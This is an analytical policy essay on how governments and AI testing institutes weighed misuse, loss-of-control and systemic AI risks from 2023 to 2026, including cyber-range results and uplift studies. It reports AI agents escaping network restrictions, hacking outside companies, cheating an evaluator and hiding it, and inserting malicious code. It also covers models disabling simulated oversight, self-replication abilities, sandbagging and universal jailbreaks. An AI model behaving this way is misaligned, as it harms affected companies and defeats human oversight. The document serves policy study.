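The Report's 2024 and 2025 editions were also inconsistent, because they gave market concentration its own section among the systemic risks but treated competition as a risk factor. This was hard to justify, since both are conditions of the market, and concentration does harm only through other events, such as a fault that spreads or a company that abuses its power. The 2026 edition is more consistent because it discusses both in the chapter on risk management.

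The strongest reason to treat competition as a risk factor, rather than a risk in itself, is that risk is defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Competition is already under way, so there is no probability to estimate, and its severity depends entirely on the accidents and attacks it makes more likely. If competition hurried testing and this led to a biological attack, a list that included both competition and malicious use as risks would count the attack twice. A ministry that added up its risks would then overstate the total.

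Unlike fraud or a model that escapes control, competition also has benefits. It lowers prices and makes customers less dependent on a single supplier. Listing "competition" as a category of risk would suggest that having fewer developers is safer. Testing might improve with fewer developers, but single points of failure would become worse.

The lack of direct evidence is a weaker objection to including competition than Bengio and colleagues' definition of a risk. They include loss of control even though much of the case for it rests on theory and laboratory experiments, so they could treat competition the same way.

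On balance, the interim edition handled the problem best. It kept competition off the list of harms but discussed it in the chapter on risks, where someone reading about cyberattacks or loss of control was likely to come across it. This leaves open which part of government should deal with competition between developers. A competition authority seems the obvious choice, but its usual job is to stop rivals from coordinating, and an agreement between two developers to delay their releases for three months of testing is a form of coordination.

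## Malicious use and what the national institutes chose to test

Competition between developers gives more people access to capable models, including people who want to do harm. How much this should worry a government depends on uplift, the testers' term for how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI system than without it. A model that recites alarming passages from a chemistry textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the book. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured uplift in some fields and what a model can do alone in others.

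### How testers measure uplift

The direct method is to give two groups of people the same task and only one group a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes such a study in biology. Non-experts wrote a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for viral recovery, the production of live virus in a laboratory. One group used frontier models and the other only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI judges feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. It has tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scale.

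Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities, and the success rate implied by 4.7 times the odds depends on the internet group's own success rate. If 20% of that group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), the rate with a model would be 54%. If only 2% had succeeded, it would be about 9%. Both are large increases, but in the second case about nine out of ten novices with a model would still fail.

Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying one out. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies completed hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model caused their success, since diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

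Studies with people take time, so testers also give the model a task on its own and compare its score with that of experts. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs scored 38%, and the best models now score about 60% higher, or roughly 61%. Testers can repeat such a test quickly on each new model, but it doesn't measure whether a novice would know which question to ask or would notice a wrong answer.

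In AISI's best-known cybersecurity tests, a model works alone to attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network. In late 2025, models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages of one nine-stage range, but seldom completed the other two. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

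The institute's most advanced range so far is Zero Energy, which it spent five months building. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defences than *The Last Ones*, and its designers did not plant a weak path for a model to find. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and their one objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

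*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

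*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several features of the test that made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. The models' safeguards were off, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, although automatic protection was running. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was unusual because it was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

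AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own judgement that both models reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Apart from the setup error, Zero Energy is good evidence about the second ability, but much weaker evidence about the first because it is a single simulated system.

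AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy result does not measure uplift. In its 2025 research agenda, the institute planned studies that, like the biology study, would compare less skilled people using AI models with people using only the internet. But if a model can complete an attack alone, anyone who could use it without safeguards would be able to do at least as much against a similar network, even with no skill. The uplift for an expert is harder to infer and might be mainly saved time.

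A model may also be able to help with a crime but refuse to do so. AISI tests this with a large set of requests for technical help with crimes, some plainly harmful and others with innocent uses. A second model grades each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Because the test measures compliance, a reply can count as substantial even if a search engine would have found everything in it.

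Determined users can also get around refusals. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it has tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. The uplift a real criminal gets therefore depends on both the model's capability and its developer's safeguards, and the Zero Energy runs measured only capability.

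### Why misuse suits a government tester

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's paper on the institute's launch, argued that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work takes someone who knows how to make one. The state already employs such people, and few governments would want AI companies to employ many of them. AISI works on cybersecurity with the National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and on scientific misuse with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

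Misuse also starts with a person's goal, so a tester can write a scenario, such as a fraudster with little technical skill who wants to impersonate a bank, and work out which steps a model would make easier. AISI develops such scenarios with the Home Office and the police. Parliament has already made fraud and hacking crimes, so the institute does not have to decide whether they are wrong. A test for loss of control cannot start this way, because nobody knows what goal a misaligned system would have.

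The legal argument is the weaker of these, since discrimination is also illegal and ministers still moved bias out of the institute. A better explanation for that decision is that universities and charities can test for bias without secret knowledge. The launch paper named several British organisations already working on such questions, including the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Cyber tests also produce scores that testers can compare across companies. In July 2026, AISI reported that two leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is useful to governments because it is roughly how long a dangerous ability takes to spread from the leading company's models to ones that criminals can download and use without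 any safeguards a company controls.

These comparisons depend on the tester's choices. AISI once raised a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by almost 10 percentage points just by improving the instructions and tools around it. More computing time also raises scores, so a low limit on it can make two models look closer in ability than they are. In July 2026 the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

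Secrecy creates another problem. AISI does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, and it left its work on dual-use science out of its published research agenda. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon. But in 2023 the government complained that outsiders could not verify the tests AI companies ran on their own models, and outsiders are now in much the same position with some of the government's tests.

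### What the British institute set out to test

The institute's three main public statements of its scope cover similar topics under different headings. AISI published its 2025 agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, in May of that year, three months after its name changed.

| Subject | Launch paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Trends report, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, weapons | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse | Cyber; chemistry and biology |
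| Safeguards | System safety and security | Safeguard analysis, as research on solutions | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Ability to deceive operators, self-copy and adapt to human intervention | Autonomous systems | Autonomy skills; loss of control |
| Effects on society | Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, democracy, discrimination | Societal resilience; human influence | Influence on people; use in critical sectors |

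Malicious use accounts for one of the four priorities in 2023 and three of the six risk domains in 2025. Part of this increase comes from splitting one heading into three, since the launch paper already covered cybercrime and biology. Coverage of criminal misuse also grew, however. In the agenda it has its own method and team, with planned studies of how AI might help with crimes through sound, images and video as well as text.

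Bias is the clearest example of a subject dropped from the testing plans. In 2023 the government planned to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and suggested that the institute might build tools to find bias in training data. Neither bias nor discrimination is among the six domains of 2025, which is consistent with Kyle's decision to leave bias to other programmes.

After it was renamed, the institute also worked on risks other than misuse. AISI described societal resilience as a new research activity for 2025 and planned to study topics including overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market and instability in markets where many AI agents interact. Several of these would fall under the Report's category of systemic risks. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for work on systemic safety, under a scheme it had opened in October 2024. It later studied whether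 chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people.

Officials' accounts of the renaming are hard to reconcile. In the announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start (UK government, February 2025). Ten months later, in AISI's review of the year, its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. AISI's published work suggests that its approach to bias and crime did shift, but that most of its other work continued as Kyle said it would.

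The government also changed what it meant by "security". In the 2023 paper, it defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft or disruption, and AI safety as understanding and preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. Under those definitions, testing whether a chatbot would help a poisoner was safety work. In 2025 ministers used "security" to refer to threats to the nation and its citizens. That meaning covers a chatbot that helps a poisoner, but it doesn't fit a discriminatory hiring tool well.

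### Loss of control and alignment before and after 2025

The institute planned from its first month to test for loss of control. The government wrote in 2023 that human overseers might become unable to constrain capable, goal-directed systems, and that tests should look for the relevant abilities. In May 2024 the institute published its first results on how well models work as agents. That August it announced research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The safety cases would cover systems more advanced than any that existed and focus on loss of control and autonomy.

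Published work on the subject increased after the renaming. Less than a month later, in March 2025, the institute was recruiting for a control team and an alignment team to counter loss of control, and for a safeguards team to counter misuse (AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*). Control researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and look for precautions that would still work, such as a second AI system that monitors the first. Alignment researchers try to prevent the misalignment. AISI funds both because it expects control methods to stop working once models become too capable for human auditors.

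At least four posts on AISI's blog from April to December 2025 are labelled "Control". In November 2025 AISI published tests of Anthropic's models for misalignment, and in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The renaming did not prevent this growth in work on control and misalignment, but it probably did not cause it either, since models were also becoming better at acting alone.

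RepliBench is AISI's main test of the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing power and staying active on a new machine. Between early 2023 and summer 2025, the best success rate on 11 of the 20 tasks rose from below 5% to above 60%. The best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

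RepliBench resembles a cyber test in that a model works alone on a task and gets a score. That makes loss of control easier for a government to test, but only as a question of capability. Propensity is harder to measure, because models can often recognise a test. AISI planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. By December 2025 it had found that some models could sandbag when instructed to, but it had found no cases of a model doing so unprompted during testing. Unprompted misconduct of another kind occurred during a routine cyber test in July 2026, when AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

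The published staffing and funding figures show the institute's growth more clearly than its priorities. Hogarth recalled that the technology department had one AI researcher in June 2023. The institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and more than 30 technical researchers by May. The government had put an initial £100 million into the task force that became the institute, and promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030 if the need remained.

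The largest published sum for alignment came after the renaming. The Alignment Project, which the institute started in summer 2025, had more than £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026, or roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Because the coalition funding the project includes companies, the total does not measure state spending. AISI says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. These figures do not show how the institute divides its own staff or budget between misuse and loss of control.

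The institute also began to describe loss of control in security terms. In the call for grant applications, AISI asked how to stop AI systems from acting in ways that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt such actions. The research agenda defines the risks from autonomous systems as misuse that escalates out of control, or harmful action by a system without meaningful human oversight. A security institute can therefore study a misaligned model as a threat, even though the same model would count as a malfunction under the Report's categories.

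### The American centre

The British and American institutes became partners in November 2023, and in April 2024 they agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. That year they published the results of two joint pre-release tests, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

Since the American centre was renamed in June 2025, NIST has told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which favours tests of malicious use. A tester can demonstrate a cyberattack in a simulated network, but nobody can demonstrate loss of control in the Report's sense unless it actually happens. The mandate does not rule out work on loss of control, because testers could still demonstrate warning signs, such as a model evading a monitor.

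In July 2026 the American centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. In 2024 the two bodies had tested American models before their public release. Both kinds of test help a government prepare for misuse, but the 2026 assessment also tracks the race between countries by measuring how far a foreign competitor lags behind. The three joint publications are a small sample of the centre's work, and it may have run many tests that it has not disclosed.

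### Singapore, Australia and the international network

Singapore, which agreed to work with the UK on safety testing in November 2023, has kept loss of control prominent in its research priorities. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out those priorities, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk in its risk assessment chapter, next to the section on evaluating systems. It also has a full chapter on control, which covers highly capable systems. Its chapters follow the stages of the work, from assessing risks and building systems to controlling them and preparing society, so malicious use does not have its own chapter. The document covers what Singapore wants researchers to study rather than what its institute has tested.

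Australia's AI Safety Institute has kept "safety" in its name, while Britain and the US have dropped the word from theirs. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Britain's AISI on evaluation methods and to share research.

The international network's joint tests mix the Report's categories. In July 2025 the network's members published an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Testers can check for accidental leaks, which are malfunctions, and fraud, which is malicious use, in similar ways, by giving an agent tools and a task and recording what it does.

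The network has also been renamed, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work but not the dangers they are trying to prevent. This suits members with different priorities, because two institutes can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on which danger matters most.

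## Did the emphasis follow observed progress?

Government testers favoured dangers they could measure, and a similar preference might explain how much attention each group of risks received in official documents. The explanation depends on three premises:

- The evidence for malicious use and systemic harm was stronger than the evidence for loss of control.
- The people who wrote the documents weighted each risk by its evidence.
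- When the evidence changed, the weight changed too.

Emphasis can mean how much space a risk gets or how firmly writers say that it is real and near. Evidence might determine one and have little influence on the other.

### What people had observed at five dates

The entries below for November 2023 come from the Bletchley summit and the British discussion paper. Those for May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 come from the editions of the Report. Those for December 2026 draw on AISI's tests, accounts of that summer's incidents and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

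| Date | Malicious use | Loss of control | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Models made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people | No system could survive and copy itself online without help | Governments saw "significant risks" to privacy and fairness from everyday AI |
| May 2024 | Too little research to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks | Experts broadly agreed that existing systems posed "no significant loss of control risk" | A warning that banks relying on one model might destabilise markets |
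| January 2025 | Scams and sexual images made without consent were well established | "Modest advancement" in relevant abilities | Privacy violations were well established |
| February 2026 | Criminals and state-linked groups used AI in cyberattacks | Models disabled simulated oversight in laboratories, but "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" | No effect on overall employment, but weaker demand for some early-career workers |
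| December 2026 | Models broke into a hardened simulated company network unaided | Agents under test broke into outside companies' real systems | Gradual effects on jobs and education |

Until the summer of 2026, loss of control had the weakest evidence of the three. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said existing systems posed no significant risk of it because their abilities were limited. In January 2025, Bengio still described loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario that would require abilities "significantly surpassing those of current systems". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeated this judgment in June, but added that evidence of the relevant abilities was growing.

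The conclusion changed little in 21 months, although the evidence behind it changed considerably. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite laboratory studies in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. Such models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that no existing system could combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world.

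The evidence for malicious use was stronger on average but very uneven. AI-generated fraud and sexual images had victims, but there was little systematic data on how common they were. Manipulation worked in experiments, but Bengio and colleagues found its real-world use "not yet widespread". The evidence on biological weapons was mostly about models' knowledge. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make such weapons, and nobody knew how much the difficulty of getting materials would still hinder an attacker. As with loss of control, researchers had measured some of the abilities a biological attack would require but had not observed one.

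Evidence for systemic harm was also weaker than the first premise suggests, at least for employment. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies in Denmark and the US that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. One study of an online labour platform found that writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Another found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Privacy violation, the systemic harm that Bengio had called well established in 2025, no longer had its own section in the following edition.

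### How far evidence decided the weight

The evidence clearly affected how firmly Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Report. They described scams as well documented and loss of control as hypothetical, and using the same tone for both would have misled readers.

Evidence had much less influence on the choice of topics. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explained that they concentrated on emerging risks because acting without evidence is hardest "where scientific understanding is thinnest". They therefore chose topics partly because they were uncertain. As a result, loss of control, among the least documented of the eight risks, got eight pages, while fake content and criminal activity, among the best documented, got five.

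The British hosts of the Bletchley summit limited its agenda to misuse and loss of control, although their own discussion paper called catastrophic loss of control hypothetical. This means they did not weight risks by evidence alone.

The clearest example of weighting risks by evidence is the American centre's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. But the word does not quite fit biosecurity, one of NIST's examples, because testers can demonstrate what information a model can provide about a pathogen but not an attack with one. If testing part of a risk is enough to make it demonstrable, loss of control also qualified, because AISI was already testing models' ability to copy themselves.

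### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a page on the September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human directed the individual steps.

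Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board as they tried to cheat on their task. Around 700 took part in the 11 July attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. An unreleased internal model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, ran 95% of the agents.

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the models' actions were unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It had turned off certain safeguards to see what the models could really do, and it wrote that its product guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. It drew lessons for both security and alignment, including that persistence is useful in a model but can amplify misalignment.

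OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one internal team noticed them using the message board and reaching the internet, and another found related activity on 27 June. An outage on 5 July led OpenAI to open a security incident, but it didn't work out what was happening until about a week after the attack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation run after the first sighting, and that European rules may not cover the internal model it blames.

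OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the incident for six days. They came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they could not use the unreleased model. Because there was so much material, they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse much of it, although Sol had taken part in the incident. Ajeya Cotra of METR called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex than previously documented misalignment incidents". The basic sequence of events is well supported, because OpenAI and the investigators both describe it, but claims about the agents' aims are less secure. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said the team's understanding of those aims had "shifted greatly" in its last days on site, when it received a much more complete set of data.

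Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the internet from a supposedly secure test environment and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. Dunton reported that agents in one of AISI's cyber tests tried to insert malicious code into a real software project in the same month as the Hugging Face breach. One company's carelessness therefore cannot explain every case, although all the known ones come from cyber tests in which people had asked the agents to attack something.

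### The UN panel before and after the breach

The UN panel had already strengthened its language about control before the attack on Hugging Face. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin covered its Preliminary Report on 1 July, ten days before the attack, and mentioned the panel's concern about losing control of increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems. The panel wrote in the report that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating, and described laboratory studies in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

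The harms that the panel could document in July were still mostly of kinds other than loss of control. It reported that child abuse images and sexual deepfakes were circulating more often, that severe mental health incidents, including deaths, had been linked to sycophantic chatbots, and that criminals were using AI in cyberattacks. The panel presented loss of control mainly as something that could follow if AI abilities kept improving faster than the methods for managing risk.

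On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel finds that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal its actions. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern as it emerges. The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but makes no recommendations.

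In the United Nations press release, Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long warned about "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" that summer. The Report's February edition lists similar conditions, but it requires abilities that could undermine human control, while the press release requires only the ability to pursue a misaligned goal. The agents had that ability, but it is doubtful that they met the February edition's stricter requirement, since OpenAI was eventually able to stop them.

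Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, whose wider criticism of the brief concerns corporate liability, also doubt that the agents had goals of their own. They argue that the system did "exactly what it was built to do". In their account, someone gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left weak rules in place, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. They also object that the panel warns readers not to take words such as "seek" and "cheat" as signs of a humanlike mind, but then describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for the group.

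The objection to the language is fair, but it weakens claims about motives more than claims about control, because a company needs to know whether its agents will evade oversight, whatever causes the behaviour. Weak network security can explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator.

Two days after the brief, Bengio spoke in stronger terms than the panel had. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* named catastrophic misuse, power concentration and loss of control as global threats. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but accepted that the future was uncertain and debated. He asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof from developers that a system is safe to train and to release.

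Loss of control was one of three threats in the speech, compared with one of eight risks in the February edition. The speech's list did not include job losses or human autonomy. The comparison is limited because the Security Council deals with war and security, so Bengio had good reason to leave out employment. He also spoke only for himself, whereas a panel of 40 members produced the brief.

### Whether the weight moved with the evidence

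The autumn of 2026 best supports the view that emphasis follows evidence. The leaders who launched the September appeal for control of frontier AI referred to that year's incidents, and the signatories of the Paris Call in November named loss of control, which earlier summit texts had not. AISI's research on control and alignment also fits this view, since it grew in 2025 as models were getting better at acting alone.

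The wording from the earlier summits fits poorly with the idea that emphasis followed observed progress. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul listed evasion of human oversight among severe risks, the same month that the interim edition reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind. In February 2025, governments in Paris left out control altogether, even though Bengio had reported modest advances in the relevant abilities only days earlier. The evidence on cyberattacks had also grown stronger, but the Paris statement did not mention them either.

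Experts who looked at the same incidents also ranked the risks differently. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference still placed misuse and crime, information integrity, and critical systems among the most pressing concerns because they had already caused considerable harm. It put loss of control in a separate group of catastrophic and existential risks, and found that people did not yet understand well enough what could trigger these risks.

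The two bodies seem to have asked different questions about the evidence. The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, so it changes little in a ranking of risks by harm already done, but it is important evidence about whether agents can evade restrictions in a real network without human direction. Besides ranking present concerns, the conference recommended early action on harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. It called for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down.

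### The evidence dilemma

Weighting risks by evidence works poorly for dangers that appear only in very capable systems. Fraud produces victims even when the tools are crude, so evidence builds up as the tools improve. Loss of control, as the Report defines it, would produce no direct cases until it happened, and people could then recover only at extreme cost, if at all. A government that waits for cases would rank loss of control last until it happened.

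Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The idea soon spread into policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quoted it at length, including the warning that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly. The UN panel used the term in July 2026 and stressed that evidence lags behind the development of AI.

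Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence can lead to "systematic neglect of certain risks". They point out that people used calls for evidence-based policy to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They propose making evidence-gathering the first aim of regulation and set out 15 goals for doing so. Casper later joined the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition.

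The comparison with tobacco fits some AI risks better than others. By 1965 doctors had studied large numbers of smokers who had fallen ill, and tobacco companies were disputing that evidence. The Bletchley papers had no comparable record to draw on for loss of control. The tobacco case is a good argument for taking documented fraud using AI seriously, but it is less informative about a danger with no cases.

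In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. They would, however, postpone work on risks that do not look plausible given foreseeable improvements, because precautions are easier to design once people know how a capability arises. Postponing depends on their view that AI progress does not usually come in large jumps when investment grows smoothly. If it did, a risk could go from implausible to urgent before anyone had prepared.

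Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that loss of control will become a serious danger once AI reaches some higher level of ability. If the danger would give no sign below that level, several years without incidents are just as likely whether or not the danger is real, so they should leave the minister's estimate at 10%.

Now suppose the danger would give some warning. If the fear is right, there is a 50% chance that a noticeable incident would have happened by now. If it is wrong, there is a 10% chance that a similar incident would have happened for some other reason. Years without an incident should then lower the minister's estimate from 10% to about 6%, and an incident should raise it to about 36%. These figures are invented, but the main disagreement about the Hugging Face breach is over how likely such an incident would be if the fear were wrong. Tucker and colleagues in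 effect argue that careless testing would produce one anyway. If they are right, an incident would be nearly as likely in either case, and the minister should hardly change the estimate.

Warning signs may also become harder to see as systems improve, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a system hid its behaviour well enough, investigators would find less evidence even as the danger grew.

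The counterargument is that without evidence, estimates of severity rest on opinion. The interim edition found no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is, and experts' views ranged from implausible to likely. More than two years later, the UN panel still wrote that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available". Tucker and colleagues conclude that governments would do better to act on corporate liability, which does not depend on a contested prediction about catastrophe. Also, if a lack of evidence never counted against a risk, anyone could demand attention for any sufficiently frightening scenario.

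The reply refutes the claim that severity alone should decide the weight, but it does not justify weighting risks by past harm alone, because a good deal of evidence can be gathered before a catastrophe. Researchers can test models for the separate abilities that loss of control would require, and can look for attempts to evade oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which monitor a list of agreed warning signs instead of waiting for an attack. A government would choose the signs beforehand, making it harder to explain away an incident afterwards or to treat every odd output as proof.

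### A year-old verdict

The Report also had to rely on evidence that was already out of date when readers saw it. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 for the edition that appeared in February 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came just over five months after publication and more than seven months after that cut-off. In December 2026, the February edition was still the latest full edition.

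The delay matters most for claims about what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year before. In July the UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, half an hour would grow in a year to between about 1 hour 40 minutes and 4 hours. By December 2026 leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", so this figure is not directly comparable with the half-hour one, but the gap is too large for the wording alone to explain.

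Under the heading "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible", Bengio and colleagues also wrote in the February edition that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Ten months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardened network typically lasted more than 15 hours and always succeeded. A model's running time is not the same as the time a human would need, but an agent that regularly lost track of its progress would not have finished.

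Verdicts on other risks go out of date more slowly. Scammers can use cheap tools that are well behind the frontier, so a year-old account of fraud is still broadly useful. The February verdict on loss of control depended on a list of abilities that systems lacked, and they gained some of those abilities within months. Part of that verdict still holds. The agents at OpenAI combined hacking, coordination and concealment over several weeks in real systems, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and they did not stop people from shutting them down.

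The UN panel has tried to shorten the delay. When the United Nations released the panel's July report, it said regular assessments and thematic briefs would follow as the technology changed. The panel's brief on the breach appeared ten weeks after the attack, but this speed had drawbacks. The panel published the brief as an advance unedited version, and its account of the incident depended on what two companies had disclosed and what three researchers had managed to examine in six days.

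Faster publication cannot remove the delay completely, because companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Before the Hugging Face breach, no outside researcher could have published a study of the model that ran most of the agents involved. A panel that relies on published research will usually describe systems that the leading developers have already surpassed.

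## Political bargaining or deliberate avoidance?

Some of the people behind the official texts have spoken about loss of control more plainly elsewhere. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, said in a speech a week beforehand that humanity might, in an extreme case, lose control of AI completely. The summit's declaration mentions only "issues of control". AI changed too little in that week to explain the difference.

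The drafters may have wanted stronger words but failed to get agreement because somebody objected, which would be bargaining. Or they may have thought loss of control serious and chosen to say less about it, which would be avoidance. Avoidance is harder to prove because it depends on what people thought. An official who said little because they doubted the danger was not avoiding anything.

### What would tell them apart

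Comparing successive drafts would mostly settle whether an omission came from bargaining or deliberate avoidance. If an early draft of the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned systems escaping human control, and a delegation had asked the hosts to remove the phrase, that would be bargaining. If the hosts had deleted it before any delegation saw the text, that would look like avoidance, though hosts who expect an objection may also drop a phrase in advance to save time.

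Finished texts give weaker clues.

| Clue | Under bargaining | Under avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| What governments say alone | Some speak plainly, but at least one resists the subject | Officials are vague in public even when they are free to speak |
| Which subjects get loose wording | Any subject the parties dispute | Loss of control more than other subjects |
| What happens when the signatories change | Wording sharpens once an objector has gone | Little changes |
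| Texts that governments do not have to approve | Plain wording | Vague wording |

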